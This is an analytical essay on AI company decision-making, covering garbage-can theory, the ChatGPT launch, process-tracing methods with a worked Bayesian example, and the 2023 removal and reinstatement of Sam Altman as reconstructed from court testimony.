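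Glynn and colleagues also studied what happens when one manager must approve every solution. Approval adds time and makes delays less predictable, because several employees' work has to pass through one person. Sometimes bypassing the manager makes the organization faster again. A safety panel that reviews every launch could become a similar bottleneck as releases speed up, and colleagues could start to bypass it without arguing that the risks are acceptable. Glynn and colleagues acknowledge that unapproved solutions may not serve the organization's goals, but their formulas measure only time and queue length. The formulas also leave out how problems move from one choice to another, so they support the original paper's claims about overload better than its claims about flight.

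Two of the original critics later built three garbage can models of their own, presented in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012). Behavior in these models could be chaotic in the short run, but longer patterns depended on how much people's preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes. Order based on timing emerged in only one of the models, and only when people's preferences also imposed some order. Timing therefore seems to work alongside the conflicting goals that Cyert and March described rather than replace them.

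### From universities to companies

Levinthal (2012), in *From the Ivy Tower to the C-suite*, argued that the garbage can model can describe corporate strategy even if everyone agrees on profit as the goal. Managers rarely understand well how to earn profit beyond the near future, so the company's technology is unclear in Cohen and colleagues' sense.

Levinthal also gave politics a larger role. The supporters of a solution have to put energy into it and also make it legitimate, which in a company they do by linking it to the corporate strategy. The strategy is usually ambiguous, so they have room to argue. At an AI company with a public mission, one executive could cite the mission to defend an early release as a way for society to get used to AI, and another could cite it to oppose the release as a commercial distraction from safety research. Levinthal's argument makes garbage can decisions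 in companies plausible, but one would have to examine a particular decision to find out how much the garbage can model explains.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after spending most of the year preparing GPT-4, a stronger model. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, GPT-4 was nearly ready after months of testing, and the company planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Then the top executives changed their minds and told employees to release a free chatbot, "Chat with GPT-3.5", in two weeks, which confused some of them.

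Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later told CNBC that the executive team had spent an entire meeting arguing about whether to release ChatGPT at all. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, he recalls that people were unsure whether it was the right thing to do or worth their time. The first doubt could have been about safety, and the second was about priorities.

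Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that the chatbot made things up and couldn't do arithmetic. OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview" and announced it with a blog post and a tweet from Altman. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million within five days.

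The same account reports that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, didn't notice the launch. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, testified in May 2026 that the board learned of it through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Altman was also on the board, so her statement can only apply to directors outside management. According to Robertson and Lopatto (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026), Toner saw screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She was not a neutral witness, since she had taken part in removing Altman in 2023 and was testifying in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

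Several of these facts fit the garbage can model. OpenAI had a model it could turn into a product before anyone had shown much demand for one. The executives went ahead without solving the known problem of false answers. Calling the release a research preview made this fault easier to accept and postponed fixing it, which resembles a decision by flight. If GPT-4 had been ready a few months earlier, OpenAI would have had little reason to launch a chatbot based on the older, weaker model.

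Other facts point more toward ordinary planning. OpenAI already intended to release chatbots in early 2023, so the executives changed the date and the model but kept the general aim. They debated the question at length, then gave a clear order with a deadline. Fear that a rival would launch first would explain the hurry, but the race that followed the launch isn't evidence that the executives had that fear beforehand. Even good evidence of the fear wouldn't prove that it drove the decision, because people who already favor a product can use a rival's progress to push for it.

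The absence of directors and safety staff also has more than one possible explanation. In the garbage can model, people miss a decision because they are busy with other work. Toner instead described a pattern of secrecy, which Eisenhardt and Bourgeois would have counted as politics. The safety employees who didn't notice the launch may have been working on GPT-4, and others may have taken part.

Most likely, a small group of executives deliberately chose to launch, and timing determined which model they used and how much scrutiny the launch received. OpenAI had not yet published its Preparedness Framework or set up the Safety Advisory Group, so no public rule required particular tests or advisers before the release. A safety researcher who wanted to delay the release because of what might happen with millions of users would also have had to persuade colleagues who didn't expect more than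 100,000.

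## How can outsiders tell what decided the matter?

ChatGPT's launch and Amodei's departure from OpenAI each fit more than one explanation, and anyone who looks only for evidence that supports a favorite theory will usually find some. Outsiders are safer listing the rival explanations first, along with what they would probably see if each were true.

Four explanations cover most of the disputed cases. The first is a safety argument, where a technical finding or reasoning about risk changes what the decision-makers do. The second is a coalition, where the outcome depends on whose support the leader needs, so the same evidence would have led to a different result under a different balance of power. The third is timing, where the outcome depends on deadlines, competing business or who happens to be present. The fourth is outside pressure, where a government, investor, customer or rival makes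 the alternative too damaging.

| What to look for | Safety argument | Coalition | Timing | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The finding comes before the decision | People take sides before the finding, or cite it afterward | A deadline or absence comes just before the decision | A demand or threat comes before the decision |
| Content of the decision | It addresses the specific danger | It gives the winning side what it wanted | It uses whatever was ready | It matches the demand |
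| Cost | The company gives up something it valued | The losing side bears most of the cost | Nobody weighs the cost carefully | Refusing would have cost more |
| Change of people | The decision survives | The decision changes | The decision changes if key people become available | The decision survives while the pressure lasts |

Executives can make a decision for appearances when it requires little sacrifice. Giving up revenue or a lead over a rival is better evidence that an argument persuaded them, although a company may also accept a delay to avoid a lawsuit. A change of leadership is the closest thing to an experiment, because the coalition in charge can change while the evidence stays the same. But new executives may know things that their predecessors didn't.

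The list is incomplete. A launch can also slip because the engineers haven't finished the software.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers who study single events use a method called process tracing, in which they test rival explanations of an event against evidence of how it unfolded step by step. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in whether failing rules an explanation out and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

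Suppose an AI company postpones a model, saying that a test showed it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the safety argument decided the matter, the executives must have known the result before they chose. Checking whether they knew is a hoop test, which can rule out this explanation but can't confirm it. A message in which the CEO wrote, before the decision, that the result had changed her mind would be a smoking gun. It would strongly support the explanation, but its absence would prove little, because few CEOs write such messages. The presence of safety staff at the meeting would be a straw in the wind, which makes the explanation only slightly more plausible.

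A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. In social science, a single piece of evidence rarely does both, so researchers combine weaker pieces. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse trainer. Someone in the trainer's household must have drugged the stable boy, which clears an outside suspect. The trainer could not have shattered his own skull, so Holmes concludes that the horse kicked him. Elimination works only if the true explanation is among those considered, which is why the unfinished software matters.

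Collier warns against treating the four categories rigidly, because the same clue can be strong or weak depending on what the investigator already knows. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the categories and ask how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Their method starts with a probability for each explanation, the prior. The investigator then imagines that each explanation is true in turn and estimates how probable the evidence would be, which is its likelihood. For explanation i and evidence E,

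P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)

The sum runs over all the explanations, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

In the hypothetical case, exactly one of the four explanations was the main cause, and each has a prior of 25%. Three pieces of evidence then turn up. The company says it postponed the model for safety. A dated message shows that the test result reached the executives before they decided. A month later, the executive who most opposed the launch leaves, and the company releases the model within days without adding any safeguards. All the likelihoods below are invented.

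| | Safety argument | Coalition | Timing | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of the company's statement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the dated message | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the sudden release | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Final probability | 18.75% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The statement is weak evidence because the company would have had reason to make it whichever explanation is true. After the dated message, the safety argument is the most probable explanation, at about 55%. The sudden release makes the coalition explanation more probable, because the release is ten times as likely under that explanation as under the safety argument. But a skeptic could reply that a new test may have shown the danger to be smaller than it first seemed. Raising the likelihood of the release under the safety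 argument from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the safety argument more probable again, by 48% to 40%. The skeptic and the original investigator now know that they disagree about this likelihood, and that the records of any second test would help settle it.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. The sudden release favors the coalition explanation over the safety argument by 10 decibels, a ratio of 10 to 1.

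Fairfield and Charman apply this scale to Chile's repeal of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Fairfield had argued that the president's public appeal to equality during an election campaign forced the right-wing opposition to accept the repeal. Members of the governing coalition told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. The strength of such evidence depends on which rival theory it is weighed against. Fairfield and Charman gave it 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, because the institutions hadn't changed, but only 3 against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose.

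The numbers are still guesses, and Fairfield and Charman concede that small differences in them can change the result when the evidence is mixed, as in the example above. Their full analysis of the Chilean case was also longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. For outsiders studying AI companies, asking what a rival explanation would predict is probably more useful than the arithmetic.

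### What people say and what they leave out

Most of the evidence about AI companies is someone's account of what happened. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such evidence as "this person said X" and asking how likely the person would be to say it under each explanation. In the Chilean case, officials credited the president's appeal, but they might have told such a flattering story even if something else had decided the matter. Fairfield and Charman counted the officials' statements as 10 decibels of evidence for the appeal, partly because they trusted these officials.

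Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and the other side's lawyers can challenge their testimony. But witnesses answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask, often years later, and may be defending their own part in the events. They can also be wrong without lying, particularly if they relied on what colleagues told them, as Ilya Sutskever did before Altman's removal in 2023.

Internal messages don't rely on later memory. Altman wrote his 2019 email about his bargain with Amodei, for example, before anyone needed to explain the split. But people write messages to persuade, and executives who expect a lawsuit may prefer to talk instead. The public usually sees only the messages that a litigant or journalist selected.

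Company statements are useful for dates and formal commitments, but communications staff and lawyers shape the stated reasons. A statement is more credible when it embarrasses the company. Leaks can reveal what a company wanted to hide, but leakers tend to be people who lost an argument or want to influence the next one. Essays by former staff often explain technical disagreements better than any other source. But these writers don't represent staff as a whole, because employees who were satisfied with a decision seldom resign and write about it. Some also own shares in the company, work for a competitor or have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

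Several sources may also repeat one original account. If a former employee learned of an event from a newspaper, their essay about it adds little to the newspaper's report. Fairfield and Charman therefore judge each new piece of evidence in light of what the earlier evidence already made likely.

Outsiders can't recover decisions that left no record, however carefully they handle their sources. Suppose a safety researcher persuades a product team to drop a risky feature before anyone has set a launch date. Nobody resigns, no court asks for the messages, and the public never learns that the feature existed. There is also no accident to investigate, because the feature was never released. Companies do announce some delays, but they can choose the ones that make them look careful.

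Public cases can mislead outsiders about how companies make decisions if fights become public more often than quiet decisions do. Suppose a company settles 80 decisions quietly by argument and 20 through fights between coalitions. If 5% of the quiet decisions and half of the fights become public, outsiders will see four decisions settled by argument and ten by coalitions. Coalitions will seem to settle 71% of decisions, when they actually settle 20%. Public cases might instead understate the role of power in real companies, if most safety concerns are quietly dropped because nobody powerful took them up. Outsiders can't tell from the public cases alone which is closer to the truth.

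Silence about a danger is evidence only if we would otherwise expect to hear about it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the guard dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared from the stable, which suggests that it knew the visitor. Collier classes even this clue as a "straw in the wind", meaning weak evidence that can't settle the question by itself. An OpenAI employee who asked for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and found no mention of a known danger would have learned something, but an outsider who has never seen such a summary learns almost nothing from not having read about the danger.

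### When analysis and politics go together

Even a full record of careful testing wouldn't prove that the tests influenced the decision. Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations often gather information for show. According to a summary of their paper by the management blog Eight to Late (2012), decision-makers may put considerable effort into collecting information and then ignore it when they decide. The volume of information serves as a sign of their competence. A long safety report might therefore show only that a company wants to look responsible. Once the report is public, though, executives may find its warnings harder to ignore.

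Managers may not accurately describe how they made a decision. Beedie School of Business' *Intuition isn’t a Substitute for Evidence-based Decision Making* describes a six-month study of financial and engineering companies. Participants said they analyzed information before making decisions, but the researchers observed managers deciding what they wanted and then having analysis done to support it. Dated drafts and test plans are better evidence than interviews because they can show whether the choice was still open when they were written.

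James Dean and Mark Sharfman studied 61 strategic decisions at 24 companies, using structured interviews with several people about each decision. In *The Relationship Between Procedural Rationality and Political-Behavior in Strategic Decision-Making* (1993), they found that procedural rationality, the extent to which managers collect relevant information and rely on analyzing it when they choose, was independent of political behavior. A decision could involve a lot of both or very little of either. Outsiders who find proof of lobbying at an AI company therefore have little reason to conclude that executives ignored the test results, or to rule out lobbying when they find proof of thorough testing.

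Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does Decision-Process Matter*, followed 52 decisions at 24 companies over time. After accounting for how favorable business conditions were and how well each company carried out its decision, they found that decisions made with more procedural rationality were more successful. Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019), reviewing the research in *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, report that political behavior had the opposite effect. In their own study of 117 decisions, politics harmed decision quality less where top executives shared power and worked closely together.

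These results weaken the claim that analysis is always just a ritual, since a pure ritual should not improve decisions. But the studies covered manufacturers and judged success from the company's point of view, so they don't show that better analysis protects outsiders. Dean and Sharfman's two papers also appear to draw on the same 24 companies, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

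One could object that arguments and coalitions are not competing explanations. People at AI companies often become allies because they share technical beliefs about risk, as Amodei's group did, and they use arguments to recruit others. Hodgkinson's *The Politics of Evidence-Based Decision Making* argues that relying on evidence is itself political, because an appearance of rationality can hide differences of interpretation, purpose and power. On this view, an argument may help form the coalition that stops a release, so both can be part of the explanation.

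The explanations do overlap, as the objection says, but process tracing can allow for this. Fairfield and Charman suggest replacing two overlapping explanations with a graded set, which here would run from "almost entirely argument" through "both equally" to "almost entirely coalition". The most useful evidence for telling neighboring grades apart is how people respond when a finding goes against their own side. If a head of product supports a delay after reading a test report, or safety researchers drop an objection after a better test, the content of the evidence has changed their positions despite their loyalties. The coalition explanation becomes more likely if everyone holds the same position before and after the result, or if executives accept a finding from an ally but dismiss a similar one from an opponent.

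These tests fail when everyone with authority already agrees. A CEO who promotes only people who share her view of the risks may never face a divided meeting, and each later decision will look as if the evidence alone settled it. Outsiders would then need to explain why she promoted the people she did.

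## Why did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman, and why did he return?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out. The reversal helps distinguish between the rival explanations because the balance of power shifted during those five days, while the evidence about Altman's conduct changed little.

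Most of the detailed evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath and obtained many of their messages. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers had a reason to look for dishonesty. The witnesses had interests too. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who supplied much of the case against Altman in 2023, have since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had little to gain from damaging it, so the parts of his testimony that hurt Altman are somewhat more credible.

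### Complaints from executives and directors

Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote down her complaints about Altman on September 30, 2022, and apparently gave them to him directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the document. Murati wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was creating chaos, and that pressure to change priorities left the company trying to do everything at once. OpenAI's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and according to Murati, Altman held that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear about them from others.

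Altman may not have chosen that target freely. Musk's lawyers argued in a filing that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wanted to see $100 million in revenue before committing its next $10 billion (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). If the lawyers were right, some of the pressure that Murati blamed on Altman began with Microsoft.

Murati later testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". The passages Field quotes from the 2022 document support this, since they are about priorities, communication and authority, and none describes a model as dangerous. But Murati also had a reason to describe her criticism this way, because she had publicly backed Altman's return, which would be harder to defend if she had considered him a threat to safety.

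The outside directors had their own disputes with Altman. They were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to Toner's deposition, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. Quora sold Poe, a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival frontier models should disqualify someone. When Toner pointed this out, Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, gave another reason for removing D'Angelo. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise the company more actively.

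The directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. They found out only because dinner guests asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and he emailed colleagues for an explanation. Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, so Toner thought he should have told them. Altman testified at the trial that he had held his position in the fund temporarily for tax reasons and had never received money from it, as Lopatto reported for The Verge.

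A third dispute was about new directors. The board considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with startup experience. When a lawyer asked Toner whether Altman had dragged his feet, she agreed and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. The dispute was about votes as well as expertise, because the board was small enough that one new director could decide whether Altman kept his job.

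### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he made no plan to do it because it wasn't feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the three outside directors, so Sutskever and the outside directors had four of the six votes if they agreed.

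According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 1, 2025, Sutskever then told the outside directors about his concerns, and they asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

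Some of what Sutskever called lying looks a lot like the promises that Cyert and March expected a leader to make to hold a coalition together. He said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Murati testified, in Robertson and Lopatto's summary, that Altman put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. A leader who does this may be trying to keep everyone's support, but people who later compare what they were told can reasonably feel deceived.

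The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, without asking Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

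### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

One accusation in the memo concerned a safety procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need this review, and that he was not telling the truth.

Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what the two men said was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the review.

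Sutskever included the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the DSB is the safety board). At his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about it himself. He said he had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. In 2023 he had thought he knew, but only from what others told him. He said he had not learned any facts since then that changed his view of the episode, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

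At the trial, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board. Neither answer addresses what Kwon had told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

Three witnesses testified about the episode, but they aren't three independent sources. Sutskever relied on Murati, and McCauley said she had seen screenshots. Only Murati described conversations with both Altman and Kwon. Her account is specific, she gave it under oath, and she acted on her doubts at the time by having the model reviewed. All this makes it more likely than not that Altman told her something untrue. It is harder to say whether he knew it was untrue. Murati called the difference between the two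 men's accounts a "misalignment", and people do misreport legal advice by accident. Kwon's recollection would help, as would any message in which he gave Altman the advice.

The dispute is also weak evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Murati said the review took place, and nobody testified that it found a serious risk. Toner didn't think highly of such reviews anyway. She said that building AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

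### The directors' reasons

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She said the directors acted on a pattern of behavior by Altman that included resistance to the board's oversight and a lack of honesty and candor. Concerns from Murati and Sutskever, she said, had materially advanced the directors' own. McCauley also blamed dishonesty. She told the lawyers that employees were copying Altman's behavior and that a culture of lying had developed, which she found extremely concerning as a director.

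McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to her decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, adds details about two of them. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to Windows Central, a director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman attended.

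| Incident | The directors' objection | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Search for new directors | Altman delayed the appointment of a safety expert | Less expertise on the board |
| Additions to GPT-4 | He overstated what the safety board had approved | Possible release without review |
| GPT-4 test in India | He didn't disclose it | Use without review |
| Launch of ChatGPT | He didn't tell the board beforehand | No chance to ask about risks |
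| Toner's seat | He falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | None directly |
| GPT-4 Turbo | He misreported legal advice | Possible release without review |

Five of the six incidents related to safety, but in nearly every case the directors objected to what Altman had said or failed to say. None of the six was a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. The list is limited evidence because McCauley was answering a lawyer who named the incidents for her. On her own, she might have chosen others or weighted them differently.

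Early press reports blamed the dismissal on Sutskever's worries about safety and the speed of development. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that this story was false and was spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI risk. The testimony partly supports him, because nobody seems to have presented a technical case for stopping a model. But he goes too far if he means that safety was irrelevant. Directors who are supposed to check whether a company handles dangerous technology responsibly depend on the chief executive for much of their information, so lies matter more there than they would at an ordinary company.

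Two remarks from the time suggest that some directors did think this way. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Sutskever told one director that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button". During the crisis that weekend, Murati texted Altman that the directors just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was relaying what she had heard from people she disagreed with, so the wording may be hers, but she wrote it long before anyone prepared for a trial.

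The struggle over Toner's seat was more plainly political. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it, but a few weeks later he joined her in removing Altman. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her before then, the board could have split three to three.

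### Five days in November

On November 16, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, the chairman, learned of the dismissal five minutes beforehand, according to press accounts collected on the blog mjtsai (2023). He lost his board seat and quit the company in protest. Altman testified that the directors told him he hadn't been consistently candid and refused to elaborate. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

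Sutskever defended the decision to the staff as necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but some began quitting. Altman went to Brockman's house to work out what to do. Over the weekend, board members called Altman about coming back.

The directors also talked to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told her fellow directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which company had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board, where Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner has denied this version. Sutskever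 and Toner both agreed to remove Altman, so neither has an obvious partisan reason to misremember the talks, but Sutskever admitted that he couldn't recall whether anyone had argued for the merger.

OpenAI's executives told the directors in a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that he was sure these weren't such circumstances.

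Murati, meanwhile, was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. According to one message, she had "rehired" him and D'Angelo knew about it. On Sunday evening the board issued a statement defending its decision, and Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name on it. When Altman asked her at about 2:30 a.m. whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and they chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

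Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board gave way. OpenAI had about 770 employees, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Murati signed first. The employees complained, among other things, that the board had replaced her against the company's best interests. Toner, however, testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

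By early Monday, Murati had told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the employees' petition. Sutskever said he reversed his position because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Altman testified that Microsoft had tempted him with a chance to focus on research, but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and people. He returned with a new board that included Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

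McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially, because Altman had known him for a long time and had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of either man. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed Sutskever, who later testified that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Zilis is the mother of several of Musk's children, so she was hardly neutral either, but her complaint explains why sworn testimony given years later matters so much in this case.

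### Why legal authority wasn't enough

The directors could fire Altman with four signatures, but they could not stop employees from leaving, and OpenAI's models depended on those employees' skills. A threat to quit is usually weak because each person who leaves has to find a job and risks being replaced. Nadella's offer removed much of that risk, and employees could make the threat together, knowing they would still work with their colleagues and under Altman.

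Employees' shares also strengthened Altman's position, because they would lose most of their value if OpenAI fell apart. While Microsoft was discussing the move, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. If Microsoft had paid, employees could have followed Altman without giving up the money, while those who stayed would have held shares in a company with hardly any staff. The messages don't show that Microsoft agreed to pay or that ordinary employees had heard the figure, so we can't infer from them how many people signed because of the money.

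Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, fear of losing the company or anger at the board's secrecy, and we can't tell which from their signatures. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his stake, worth about $4 billion. Employees with much smaller holdings may have cared more about theirs.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had influence because OpenAI depended on its money and computing power, which organizational researchers call resource dependence. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. With those rights and OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work on its own. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control.

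But OpenAI was divided, and its executives were using Microsoft's power against their own board. Murati texted Altman that she hoped Nadella could help undo the board's decision. She sent most of the messages between her and Nadella, and she asked him to make a public statement supporting the OpenAI team so that it wouldn't lose researchers to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or to Musk.

The directors suffered most from Murati's failure to defend them to the staff. They had relied heavily on her evidence. Field quotes Toner as saying that Murati had been waiting to see how the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind". Toner also called her "remarkably passive" and said that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations.

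Murati said that the board had neither followed a trustworthy process nor been open about its reasons, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consider Altman a bad manager and still think that removing him this way would do more harm. She had documented her complaints and asked him to change, which isn't the same as asking for his dismissal. The directors may have assumed that she would support their conclusion because she had supplied so much evidence.

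Secrecy also caused problems, but the directors could not easily avoid it. Sutskever thought that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them, so the directors told almost nobody. This protected their majority until the vote but left them without allies afterward. They hadn't prepared the staff, Microsoft or a permanent successor, and they explained so little publicly that employees could not judge their reasons. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

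### Applying the four explanations

Technical findings about safety explain very little of the removal. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, probably since before the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, and he collected the screenshots after he had made up his mind. The outside directors may have been more open to persuasion. Toner said the executives' evidence strengthened her concerns, and she and McCauley had direct experience of some incidents, such as the startup fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo. Evidence about Altman's honesty persuaded them, though they cared about honesty partly because of what OpenAI was building.

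The coalition explanation accounts for why the board could act. Sutskever said that removing Altman wasn't feasible under the earlier board. This is probably the strongest evidence outsiders will get, because he described the condition he was waiting for and acted once it was met. It doesn't show that his complaints were a pretext, since someone with a sincere and well-founded complaint would also have to wait for the votes.

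Chance helped create the opportunity to remove Altman. The earlier directors had left for different reasons, and no one had arranged their departures to weaken him. The deadlock over new appointments then kept the resulting majority in place for a few months. If the board had filled the empty seats in the summer of 2023, even with people chosen for their expertise, Sutskever might have been in the minority again. There is much less evidence that outside pressure played a part. Microsoft's demand for revenue may have contributed to the strain between Altman and Murati, but no investor or government seems to have asked for Altman's removal.

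Altman's return is easier to explain than his removal. The directors gave way because employees, executives and Microsoft had combined against them. If the directors had changed their minds about his honesty, at least one of them would probably have cited new evidence that cleared him, and none of those who testified did. Sutskever signed the petition in order to save the company, and Murati supported Altman's return but still stood by her criticisms of him years later. The internal and outside pressure can't be fully separated, because Nadella's offer strengthened the employees' threat and Microsoft would have had much less to offer Altman without the employees.

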